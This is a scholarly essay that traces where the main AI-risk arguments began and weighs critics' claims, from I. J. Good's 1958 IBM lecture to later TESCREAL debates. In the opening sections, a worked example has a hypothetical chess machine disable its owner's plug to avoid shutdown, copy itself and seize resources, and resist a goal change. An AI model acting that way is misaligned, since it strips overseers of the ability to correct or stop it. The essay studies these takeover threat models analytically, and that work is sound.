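# Where the Core AI Risk Arguments Were First Formulated: California, the Universities and the Internet

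## The four arguments and how to say where each began

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life or permanently remove human control over the future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to extinction, and call the second the more prominent concern in the literature. In the first, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by designing a new pathogen. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests and people fail to stop it. The case for this second route rests mostly on four arguments: the intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and value fragility. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) presents all four together. It was published by the Machine Intelligence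 Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem since 2000, at first under another name.

Critics often describe these ideas as products of Californian culture, particularly that of Silicon Valley. Testing that description requires stating each argument clearly and agreeing on how to decide where an argument comes from. The second step is harder than it sounds.

### The arguments, with a chess machine as the example

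*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute talk Steve Omohundro gave to AI researchers in Memphis in March 2008. He made his case with a robot whose only instruction was to win at chess, since few people expect such a machine to do harm.

The intelligence explosion is the claim that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design better ones still, in a runaway process. It has two premises. The first is that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work beats them at that too. The second is that each improved machine can repeat the step from a higher level. If both hold, the first such machine leads before long to machines far beyond any human. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. The chess machine has a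 clear reason to improve itself, because a better search algorithm improves every later game, so an hour spent on the algorithm can help it more than an hour spent on a game. MIRI adds that the machine could also buy or steal computing time. The runaway is the doubtful part. Thorstad (2024), a critic of the hypothesis, remarks on how ambitious its claims are, and the most ambitious ones depend mainly on the second premise. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the chess machine keeps getting better, but more and more slowly.

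The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence narrowly as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. That skill can serve any end, so a chess machine may become a better planner than any human who ever lived and still have checkmate as its only goal.

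An obvious objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that some goals are foolish or wrong. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a machine could be superb at planning, and therefore powerful, without the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he isn't stupid. Bostrom also admits small exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The larger limit is that the thesis covers only which machines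 could exist in principle, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, getting smarter, and having more energy and matter all help with nearly every goal. A capable planner picks whatever helps its goal, so it will tend to pursue these things whatever it was built to do, unless something in its design prevents it.

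Omohundro puts this in economic terms. A rational agent acts as if it gives each outcome *o* a score *U(o)*, its utility, and picks the action *a* with the highest expected score. The expected score is the sum over all outcomes of *p(o | a) × U(o)*, where *p(o | a)* is the probability of the outcome given the action. Suppose, with invented figures, that the score is the number of games won, and that the machine expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running. There is a one in ten chance its owner will unplug it tonight, and disabling the plug would take the time of five games. Doing nothing then has an expected score of 900 games and disabling the plug has 995, so the machine disables the plug, without fearing death or disliking its owner. For the same reason it would copy itself onto other computers and take resources from people who were using them, and Omohundro says it would behave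 "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would also protect its goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's company, describes the robot resisting an owner who wants it to care about checkers as well, because playing checkers would leave less time for chess.

Real chess programs don't do this, and Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, gives a good reason. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of positions it searches, and that space doesn't include its plug. This seems right about existing chess programs, and it shows that the argument needs a system that has a model of the world, including itself and its plug, and chooses actions in that world. Omohundro assumes such a system from the start, and whether engineers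 will build one is a separate question.

Bostrom's version is also more careful than the slogan. He says that "many" agents are "likely" to pursue these means, and he limits the most alarming case, unlimited expansion, to an agent with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. A modest goal gives less protection against such expansion than one would think. He imagines a machine that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps using resources to check that there are 32. A machine told to win a single game of chess could likewise go on checking the result for ever.

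Value fragility is the claim that a powerful optimizer with an almost correct goal could produce a future almost worthless to us if the goal leaves out even one part of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued this in *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Human values have many separate parts, and losing just one of certain parts would make nearly everything else lose its worth. A powerful optimizer makes the world fit its goal, so whatever its builders forgot to include will not turn up by accident.

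Suppose the owners of the chess machine rewrite its instructions so that it must keep people alive, healthy, free of pain and delighted by chess, but forget that people get bored. The machine works out which game gives the most delight and has everyone play it, move for move, forever. The boredom example is Yudkowsky's, though his version has no chess. MIRI compares the problem to dialling a telephone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to somebody who is 90% the right person. MIRI also distinguishes fragility from a related thesis, the complexity of value, which says that even an idealized account of what people want would take a very long description. A long description need not be fragile, just as a long novel can still be understood with a page missing.

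Readers objected at once in the comments under the essay, which LessWrong, a discussion site for this circle, lists as *What is human morals and metamorals?* One commenter points out that the scoring function of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had 8,000 parts. He says that if they were all thrown away, anyone who knew that the aim was to win could rebuild something that did the job, and he suggests that human values may be implementation details of the same kind. Another commenter answers that the parts would matter a great deal to a Deep Blue that enjoyed them for their own sake, as people enjoy friendship and novelty whether or not these serve some further purpose. The reply seems stronger, but only to someone who already thinks that human values have no simpler aim behind them.

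### How the arguments combine

None of the four arguments is enough on its own to predict a disaster. An intelligence explosion would make an AI powerful. Orthogonality means that a powerful AI need not have good goals. Convergence makes most goals dangerous in a powerful AI, even a goal as innocent as playing chess, and fragility makes good goals hard to write down.

Removing each argument in turn shows what it contributes. Without the explosion, the chess machine still has a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, but the owner may be smarter than the machine and have time to try again. If orthogonality is false in the strong sense that high intelligence brings decent goals with it, the other three arguments hardly matter. Without convergence, a machine whose only goal is to play chess would just play chess. Fragility extends the warning about careless builders to careful ones as well.

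Some links between the arguments are stronger than others. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, found two named theses in Bostrom's paper and a third that the paper uses without stating, which the blogger supplied. Swoboda and colleagues give the whole chain in five steps: it is hard to specify what we want, AI systems will probably adopt certain instrumental goals, their abilities may quickly surpass ours, they will resist correction, and by then they will be able to defeat it. The difficulty of specifying goals takes the place of the orthogonality thesis in this version, which suggests that the thesis is mainly a reply to people who expect intelligence to bring good values with it.

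If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then a superintelligence with good goals is also possible. MIRI draws this conclusion but adds that achieving it would take a lot of work. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader accepts that a slightly wrong goal, pursued without limit, would probably give a dull universe, but says this requires a single agent with an overwhelming lead. The reader argues that competition among many agents would stop any one goal from being pursued that far. On this view, the fragility argument depends on an intelligence explosion, or on something else that produces one winner.

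### Five questions about place

To say where an argument began, one can ask where its author lived, who employed them, where and to whom they first presented the idea, who published it, and who paid for the work.

People tend to ask only one of these questions. Imagine a logician who lives in Lisbon and works remotely for a university in Toronto. She first presents her argument at a workshop in San Diego, a publisher in the Netherlands prints it, and a foundation in Palo Alto pays for her year of research. Each of the five questions then has a different answer. A writer could cite two true facts to call the argument Californian, or two others to call it European.

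Real cases come close to this. In his doctoral thesis on the theory of learning agents, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike (2016) thanks the Australian National University for scholarships, universities in Alberta and Freiburg for hosting him, MIRI for making it possible to run workshops, and several bodies, including Google DeepMind, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for travel money. Good's 1965 paper shows the problem with asking only one question. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* maps the idea to Oxford, where Good held research posts when the paper appeared. The map is correct about his employer but leaves out the earlier steps listed in Good's own note, which the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. He gave a talk at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and another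 to an engineers' meeting in January 1963, wrote a first draft that April, and revised it in May 1964.

Los Angeles is in California but some 350 miles from the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco that includes Silicon Valley, and San Diego is further still. A talk in Los Angeles can therefore count as evidence for a claim about "Californian" ideas but not for one about Silicon Valley. Writers who move from the first claim to the second are asserting the second with evidence only for the first.

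How much weight each of the five answers deserves also depends on the claim. If the claim is that a local culture produced an idea, the author's home and first audience matter most, and the publisher's address hardly matters. If the claim is that rich donors bought the idea, what matters is who paid and when. Money that arrives after an author has published an argument can explain how it spread but not how it arose. Essays that first appear on a blog are harder to place, because they are delivered and published at the same moment and their readers may live anywhere. Often the author's home and employer are the only locations that can be firmly established.

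"Published" also covers several different things. A peer-reviewed journal sends a paper to independent experts. Bostrom's paper, which came out in the journal *Minds and Machines*, thanks three anonymous referees, and the Australian National University's record of Chalmers's *The singularity* marks it as a peer-reviewed article. Review of conference papers varies a lot between conferences, and a chapter in an edited book usually has to satisfy an editor. A self-published page needs only its author's approval. Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the economics of the intelligence explosion falls between the last two, because it was published by MIRI, his own institute. The type of publication shows who outside the author's circle had looked at an argument before it came out, which bears directly on any claim that the ideas belong to a closed subculture. It doesn't settle whether the argument is good.

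### The idea, its name and its full defence

The last complication is that an argument may be named, or first fully defended, later than it was first stated and by someone else. The first statement is the earliest known text that gives the argument. A full defence sets out the premises and answers objections.

The idea of instrumental convergence is older than its name. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), a conference paper with a Palo Alto address, describes "drives", tendencies that an AI system of any design will have unless its makers counteract them. Four years later Bostrom, writing from Oxford, called this instrumental convergence. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. Most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, he observes, but nobody has a drive to do it. The phrase therefore comes from Oxford,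 while the idea goes back at least to Omohundro's Palo Alto paper. Good's paper, by contrast, contains both the name and the idea of the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers's detailed philosophical treatment came 45 years later.

The first statement of an argument should be about machines, or at least artificial minds, and should contain the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Bostrom, for example, compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Hume, who died in 1776, wrote nothing about thinking machines, so he is a precursor of the thesis rather than its first author. Counting precursors as first authors would trace nearly every modern argument back to philosophers in Scotland or Greece.

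Jamie Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes a method that can also be used to trace the AI risk arguments. Harris followed the reference lists of important works backwards and later citations forwards, and gave more attention to texts that seemed to have arisen independently. He found that researchers were often unaware of colleagues working on the same question. The same could easily be true of AI risk. If so, an early text may be the first statement of an argument and still have had no influence on the people who made it famous. Influence is easy to trace when there is a citation, such as Bostrom's footnote to Omohundro. Blog essays seldom have reference lists, so the links between posts have to be used instead.

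## What critics claim about the origins of AI risk arguments

Critics of Silicon Valley's beliefs take much of their vocabulary from "The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. Barbrook and Cameron used the name for a mix of counterculture, free-market belief and faith in technology that they saw on the US West Coast. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, read the essay as claiming that a profound global change began on the West Coast in the 1970s, and that the belief system behind it rested on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change.

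The essay came from London. In an interview with Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), Barbrook recalls that he and Cameron were setting up a master's course in hypermedia at the University of Westminster and wanted to work out why they weren't just copying the West Coast. Friends at *Mute*, a London arts and politics magazine, printed the essay first. It then spread through Nettime, a mailing list with many American subscribers that Barbrook nevertheless calls very European, and the academic journal *Science as Culture* later published it. Most of its first readers were probably European. Twenty years later, an institute in Amsterdam reissued it in Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015).

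Barbrook says he and Cameron were too busy with the syllabus and fundraising in 1995 to do any research in the Bay Area. They used the books and magazines on their shelves and whatever they could find online, and Barbrook could also draw on a summer of doctoral research in California in 1981. That is thin evidence for a claim about what a region believed. He still holds that this mixture of "hippiedom and neoliberalism" could have arisen only in California in the 1990s, and he can't imagine it in Boston. He limits the claim by comparing it to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*, from which he and Cameron took their title. He says Marx and Engels did not think all Germans shared the politics they were attacking, only that such politics could have appeared nowhere else at the time.

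Barbrook and Cameron claim a Californian origin only for a kind of optimism about the internet. They published thirty years after Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, thirteen years before Omohundro's on AI drives and seventeen before Bostrom's on orthogonality. People who expect technology to set individuals free have little reason to warn that a future machine may kill everyone. But these optimists and the people who warn about AI both assume that machines will shape the future more than governments or voters will. In 2023 Barbrook told Schneider that the Californian Ideology was reproducing itself in crypto and AI, meaning that hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs were mixing there again. He was talking about start-ups and did not discuss human extinction.

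### Gebru and Torres on seven movements

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, offer a genealogy that includes the fear of AI. Their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", appeared in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. DAIR's project page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, opens with the question "How did AGI come to be a dominant goal in AI?" The paper is therefore mainly about why companies want to build such machines, and it treats the warnings about them as part of the answer.

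According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read primary texts by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, took facts about projects and money from investigative journalism, and relied on existing scholarship for the history of eugenics and transhumanism. This is a good way to find links between people but a weaker way to find out how much the links matter, since that would require a comparison with people who wanted or feared AGI and had no such links.

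TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Torres explained it to general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, before Gebru and Torres's paper came out. Torres calls transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, the backbone of the group. The next three movements are variants of it. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect technology to advance beyond human understanding, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, and Cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer the universe. A nineteenth-century Russian movement was also called Cosmism, but Gebru and Torres mean the version put forward by Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher whom Torres credits with naming AGI.

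The last three are Rationalism, a community that grew out of Yudkowsky's site LessWrong and tries to improve human reasoning; effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the huge number of people who may live in the far future. At a public event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru remarked that the "TESC" movements are transhumanist while the "REAL" ones don't have to be. She finds a habit of maximising some quantity of value in all seven.

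Critics trace the arguments back to eugenics. Jaiswal writes that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of it. The first began with Francis Galton, a Victorian Englishman, and aimed to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. In this account, transhumanism connects the two waves because eugenicists of the first wave developed it. Torres's main example is the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres call the tradition Anglo-American, and the early figures they name here are English.

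Besides this ancestry and a large overlap in membership, they list three features that the movements share. The first is a belief that technology will bring either paradise or apocalypse. The second is discriminatory attitudes, for which they cite as evidence quotations, some members' support for the political scientist Charles Murray, and a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the first eugenicists. The third is influence, especially in the technology industry, through billionaires who have put very large sums into the movements and their projects.

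Torres writes that transhumanism matters partly because of "its ubiquity in Silicon Valley", and that longtermism has "a large following in Silicon Valley and among the tech elite". The examples are Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which wants to merge brains with AI, the $180 million that Sam Altman of OpenAI put into a longevity start-up, and Musk's praise for one of Bostrom's papers. These are good evidence of influence, but they all date from after Good, Omohundro and Bostrom had published, so they have no bearing on where the arguments began.

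Torres also claims that people in these movements wanted AGI because they expected it to bring utopia, and that some of them began to worry the plan would backfire as AGI came closer. The dates don't fit this well. At the Truthdig event, Torres placed Yudkowsky's change of mind in the early 2000s, when nobody was close to building AGI, and Good's 1965 paper is older than every organised movement on the list.

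### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics tend to conflate three claims. The birthplace claim is that people in California, or more narrowly the Bay Area, first formulated the AI risk arguments. The descent claim is that the arguments grew out of transhumanism and, through it, eugenics. The function claim is that the arguments now benefit people in Silicon Valley, for instance by attracting money to their companies or drawing attention away from harm that AI already does.

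These critics give much less support to the claim of a Californian birthplace than one would expect. Gebru and Torres describe Bostrom as an Oxford philosopher, and Torres lists a Cambridge research centre among the bundle's institutions. They come closest to a Californian origin in Gebru's remark that the state was "the mecca of eugenics in the 20th century". She adds that others have written about eugenics and the founders of AI, but that the direct link that surprised her was in Goertzel's writings on Cosmism and AGI.

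In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) lists the belief that AI will either save us or kill us all among Silicon Valley's "origin stories". The term comes from anthropology. In the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, Bronisław Malinowski found that a myth about ancestors emerging from the earth at particular spots justified present claims to the land there. An origin story in this sense gives authority to the people who tell it, wherever they got it from. Schmer-Galunder is therefore making a function claim about Silicon Valley, and she traces the story itself to other places. She follows it back to Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend, and thinks that English-language science fiction of the mid-twentieth century did most to shape it. The story is also looser than the four arguments, since a tale of rebelling robots doesn't explain why a machine whose only goal is to win at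 chess would stop its owner from unplugging it.

The descent claim has been the most popular with later writers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) adopt it from Gebru and Torres to explain why AI safety research neglects racism. They had a language model classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over that period. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities, which Silva and Oduro attribute to the field's intellectual roots.

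Part of that result follows from how they classified the papers. The model had to put each one in a single class. They defined AI ethics to include research on discrimination and AI safety to cover misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so a paper about racist face recognition would count as ethics. They present these definitions as a design choice, and another of their figures depends less on them. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The separation between the two fields therefore looks real, but eugenic ancestry is only one possible explanation. Another is that 94% of the safety papers in their data rely on automated metrics, which researchers can run without meeting the people an AI system affects.

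The case that AI risk arguments descend from transhumanism would be stronger if it showed that Good, Omohundro, Bostrom or Yudkowsky took an argument from a transhumanist source, or that the argument needs a premise only a transhumanist would accept. Membership in a movement is weaker evidence. Torres calls two of the four, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, colleagues in the early Extropian movement. But membership can mean very little on Torres's terms, because anyone with a link to more than one of the seven movements counts as a "TESCREAList". Longtermism came out of effective altruism, so nearly every longtermist qualifies.

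Almost all the critics make the function claim in some form. Gebru and Torres, in Jaiswal's summary, say that talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tested something similar on 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He coded each sentence for excessive trust in technology, and scored each text by subtracting the number of statements against such trust from the number in favour. The executives often admitted a risk and then offered more technology as the remedy. He counts the Californian Ideology as an earlier form of the same trust but doesn't claim that the risk arguments began there. He also found that the executives disagreed widely and moved further apart after the launch of ChatGPT, which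 makes it hard to say that the arguments serve one purpose for one group. He treats his scores as a rough guide and says they don't measure what anyone believes.

### A reply from Ozy Brennan

The writer Ozy Brennan answered Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk* that concedes the label has a use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Outsiders who don't know these shared assumptions will find the quarrel hard to follow.

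Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of each person in it. According to Brennan, many effective altruists accept the arguments about dangerous AI but reject transhumanism. If that is right, the arguments can persuade people who aren't transhumanists, which counts against the idea that they depend on transhumanism. It doesn't settle who thought of them first.

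Brennan also thinks the disagreement is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. Someone who believes AI could drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This goes too far. Torres objects that longtermists count trillions of possible future people as a reason to act, and a person who counts them will give weight to a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction that others might ignore. Brennan has a point at higher probabilities, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough for alarm. Brennan notes that Torres, for example, rejects longtermism but still supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

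### When an origin counts against an argument

Even if the critics are right about where the arguments began and what they descend from, that alone is no reason to reject them. Judging a claim true or false merely by its origin is the genetic fallacy. Galton, who gave eugenics its name, also introduced correlation into statistics, and his politics have no bearing on whether a given correlation holds. Likewise, the fact that Barbrook and Cameron wrote their account of California in London doesn't make it false.

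Still, origins are sometimes relevant. If a hiker discovers that her compass needle is stuck, north may lie where it points, but the compass no longer gives her any reason to think so. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It holds that people should stop relying on a belief if the process that led them to it would have done so whether or not it was true, and they have no independent reason for it.

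Under probability theory, someone who learns that a group believes a claim should multiply the odds of the claim by the chance that the group would believe it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would believe it if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a circle of technology enthusiasts would come to think AI dangerous with a probability of 0.8 if it is dangerous and 0.2 if it isn't. Their belief then multiplies the odds by four. If their culture would lead them to the same belief with a probability of 0.8 in either case, the ratio is one, and an outsider learns nothing from their belief. To show that their belief is evidence that AI is safe, critics would have to show that the ratio is below one, meaning that such people are more likely to believe this sort of claim when it is false.

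The calculation applies to people who take the claim on trust. A reader who has checked the premises doesn't need to know who wrote them. The arithmetic that leads the chess machine to disable its plug gives the same result in Palo Alto and in Lagos, and Bostrom's case for orthogonality can be checked in the same way.

Other premises are harder to check, so a writer's background matters more. When the early authors wrote, nobody could observe whether machines would undergo runaway self-improvement, so readers had to rely on an author's judgment. An author surrounded by people who hoped for a fast transformation may have accepted the premise too readily. Value fragility depends on intuitions about which futures would be worthless. If the people who share those intuitions mostly have similar educations and outlooks, their agreement is weaker evidence of what people in general value.

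The history of an argument can also show which of its premises to examine. Gebru and Torres say that the idea of intelligence in these circles comes from IQ testing and the eugenicists who promoted it. That is a reason to look closely at any step that treats intelligence as a single quantity that a person or machine has more or less of. Good's core premise holds up reasonably well, because it requires only that a machine be better than people at designing machines. Looser versions, which claim that a machine with an enormous IQ can therefore do anything, are weaker.

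The culture around an argument also affects which objections people raise. Silva and Oduro describe AI safety as an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terms and sources. The lack of a good rebuttal inside such a group is weaker evidence that an argument is sound than the same lack would be in a field full of rivals. Skeptics' claims call for similar caution. Andreessen, who puts the probability of disaster very low, invests in technology companies and would have a motive to say so whether or not it was true.

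Independent discovery weakens a debunking argument most, because if someone with no connection to a culture reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning, the culture can't be the whole explanation. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio may be examples, since Gebru says that both came from outside the bundle and now warn of catastrophe. But she also reports that Bengio's views changed after he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which she and Torres place inside it. If so, the arguments persuaded a well-informed outsider, but he did not discover them for himself. Good is a better candidate because he published his argument more than twenty years before the Extropians organised, though it remains unclear whether he owed anything to the older transhumanism of Huxley's generation.

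## I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion, 1959–1965

Irving John Good was a British statistician who came to the subject of machine intelligence through wartime code-breaking. He was born Isidore Jacob Gudak, the son of a watchmaker who had escaped the pogroms in Poland and settled in London. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* how Britain's chess champion recruited Good, then a young Cambridge mathematician, to Bletchley Park, where the British read German military messages. Good became Alan Turing's chief statistician there and one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. He and Turing played chess and Go and talked about machines that might one day think.

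Where Good introduces the phrase "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper, he cites three of his own earlier texts. The oldest is a 1951 review of Douglas Hartree's lectures on calculating machines, published in the journal of the Royal Statistical Society under the heading *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. He spent one sentence on this and did not describe a runaway process, so the review is not a first statement of the argument.

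### A lecture at IBM

The first statement came seven years later, on 17 December 1958, when Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM printed the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The title page gives his affiliation as the Royal Naval Scientific Service, a British government body. Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, a machine that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to imitate nerve cells and learn to tell shapes apart. Good was not greatly impressed. He listed among Rosenblatt's main contributions a good name and a lot of publicity, which had helped to bring in a grant of $100,000.

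Good ends by arguing that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to designing a better one. At that point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody will need to work. Good doesn't say whether the result will be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thinks that will depend on how the machines behave, so the most important thing is to give them the aim of serving people.

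He also expected the change to be fast. He thought no artificial brain would be much use until it came near a "critical size", and that soon after that there would be a great many very good ones. He therefore put special value on programming ordinary computers to do intelligent tasks, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

A surprising amount of the modern debate is already in those two paragraphs, including the risk of extinction, the importance of the machine's goal, and a proposal for slowing things down. But Good gives no reason why a machine without the right aim would harm anyone, and he does not suggest that the right aim might be hard to write down. The ideas of instrumental convergence and value fragility later filled those gaps. The writer Vernor Vinge complained in 1993 that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea,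 which is fair to the 1965 paper but not to the lecture.

Good's lecture is the earliest known text to argue that a machine's skill at designing machines would itself set off an intelligence explosion, though others had come close. Chalmers notes that John Campbell told a similar story in "The Last Evolution", a 1932 work of science fiction. In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a learning machine that could make other machines better adapted to their surroundings. Turing had expected machines to overtake people, and the mathematician John von Neumann had talked of progress approaching a "singularity".

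Barrat dates these events too late. He says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the idea of the intelligence explosion began with the talks of 1962. He also connects the idea to the crises of the 1960s, including the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy, but none of these had happened when Good spoke at Yorktown Heights. Barrat's other explanation fits the dates better. In a 1996 interview, Good said that he wrote his essay after looking into artificial neural networks, and he was already examining them in the lecture.

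Good's references don't include Julian Huxley, whose transhumanism is the other possible source. In 1959 Good cites brain scientists, statisticians and engineers, and the alphabetical list in the 1965 paper goes from the psychologist Donald Hebb to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, with no entry for Huxley. That doesn't rule out an influence, since people rarely cite what they picked up in conversation. But neither text depends on a transhumanist premise. Good doesn't propose to improve human beings, and he treats the machines as separate from us, as servants if all goes well.

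### The famous paper and its addresses

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its lasting name. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He concludes that, since designing machines is one of those activities, an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and History of Information both end the quotation before that proviso, which makes Good sound more optimistic than he was.

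Good answers two objections. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replies that such a machine could instead improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replies that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

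The intelligence explosion argument takes up very little of the 58-page paper. The rest is mostly a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meaning, which Good thought the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need. He predicted that the first such machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network, learn partly by reward and punishment, and be good with language. This description fits today's language models fairly well. He also suggested linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, and wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

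Good's 1965 paper is only partly an Oxford paper. Its byline gives both Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton in Berkshire, and it was published in *Advances in Computers*, a series from Academic Press in New York. The central argument had appeared in print in New York State six years earlier, under the name of a British naval research service.

The only link to California is a talk Good gave in Los Angeles in October 1962, nearly four years after the IBM lecture. It was part of a conference on the "conceptual aspects of biocommunications", meaning brains and signals, at the University of California's Neuropsychiatric Institute. His note doesn't record how much of the talk, if any, was about the explosion. The title of the other talk behind the paper, given to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), refers to semantics and the economical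 construction of an artificial intelligence.

Good also thanks a Mrs Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for the typing. IDA is very probably the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. If so, people in or near the American defence establishment probably did some of the work on the text, though a typist's employer is weak evidence of who paid for the ideas. The evidence of IBM's support is stronger, since its Machine Organization Department sponsored the 1958 lecture. The argument is therefore linked to a navy, a computer company, two universities and probably a defence institute, but not to the Bay Area.

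### Why survival was supposed to depend on it

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good barely explains this claim. He says later that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the problems they create as well as those "created by microbes and men". The economist C. F. Carter had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He adds that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

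Barrat suggests that Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them, and notes that Good had already seen a computer help to win a war. This reading is reasonable, and Good later described the sentence as his words during the Cold War. He had been more guarded in 1962, in a chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence (the third of the texts he cites). He wrote that the machines would need to give useful political and economic advice, partly to make up for the problems they caused, such as unemployment and, once they had eliminated disease, overpopulation.

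Barrat claims that Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE's Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biographical note. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, his assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks people cannot prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition, and writes of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

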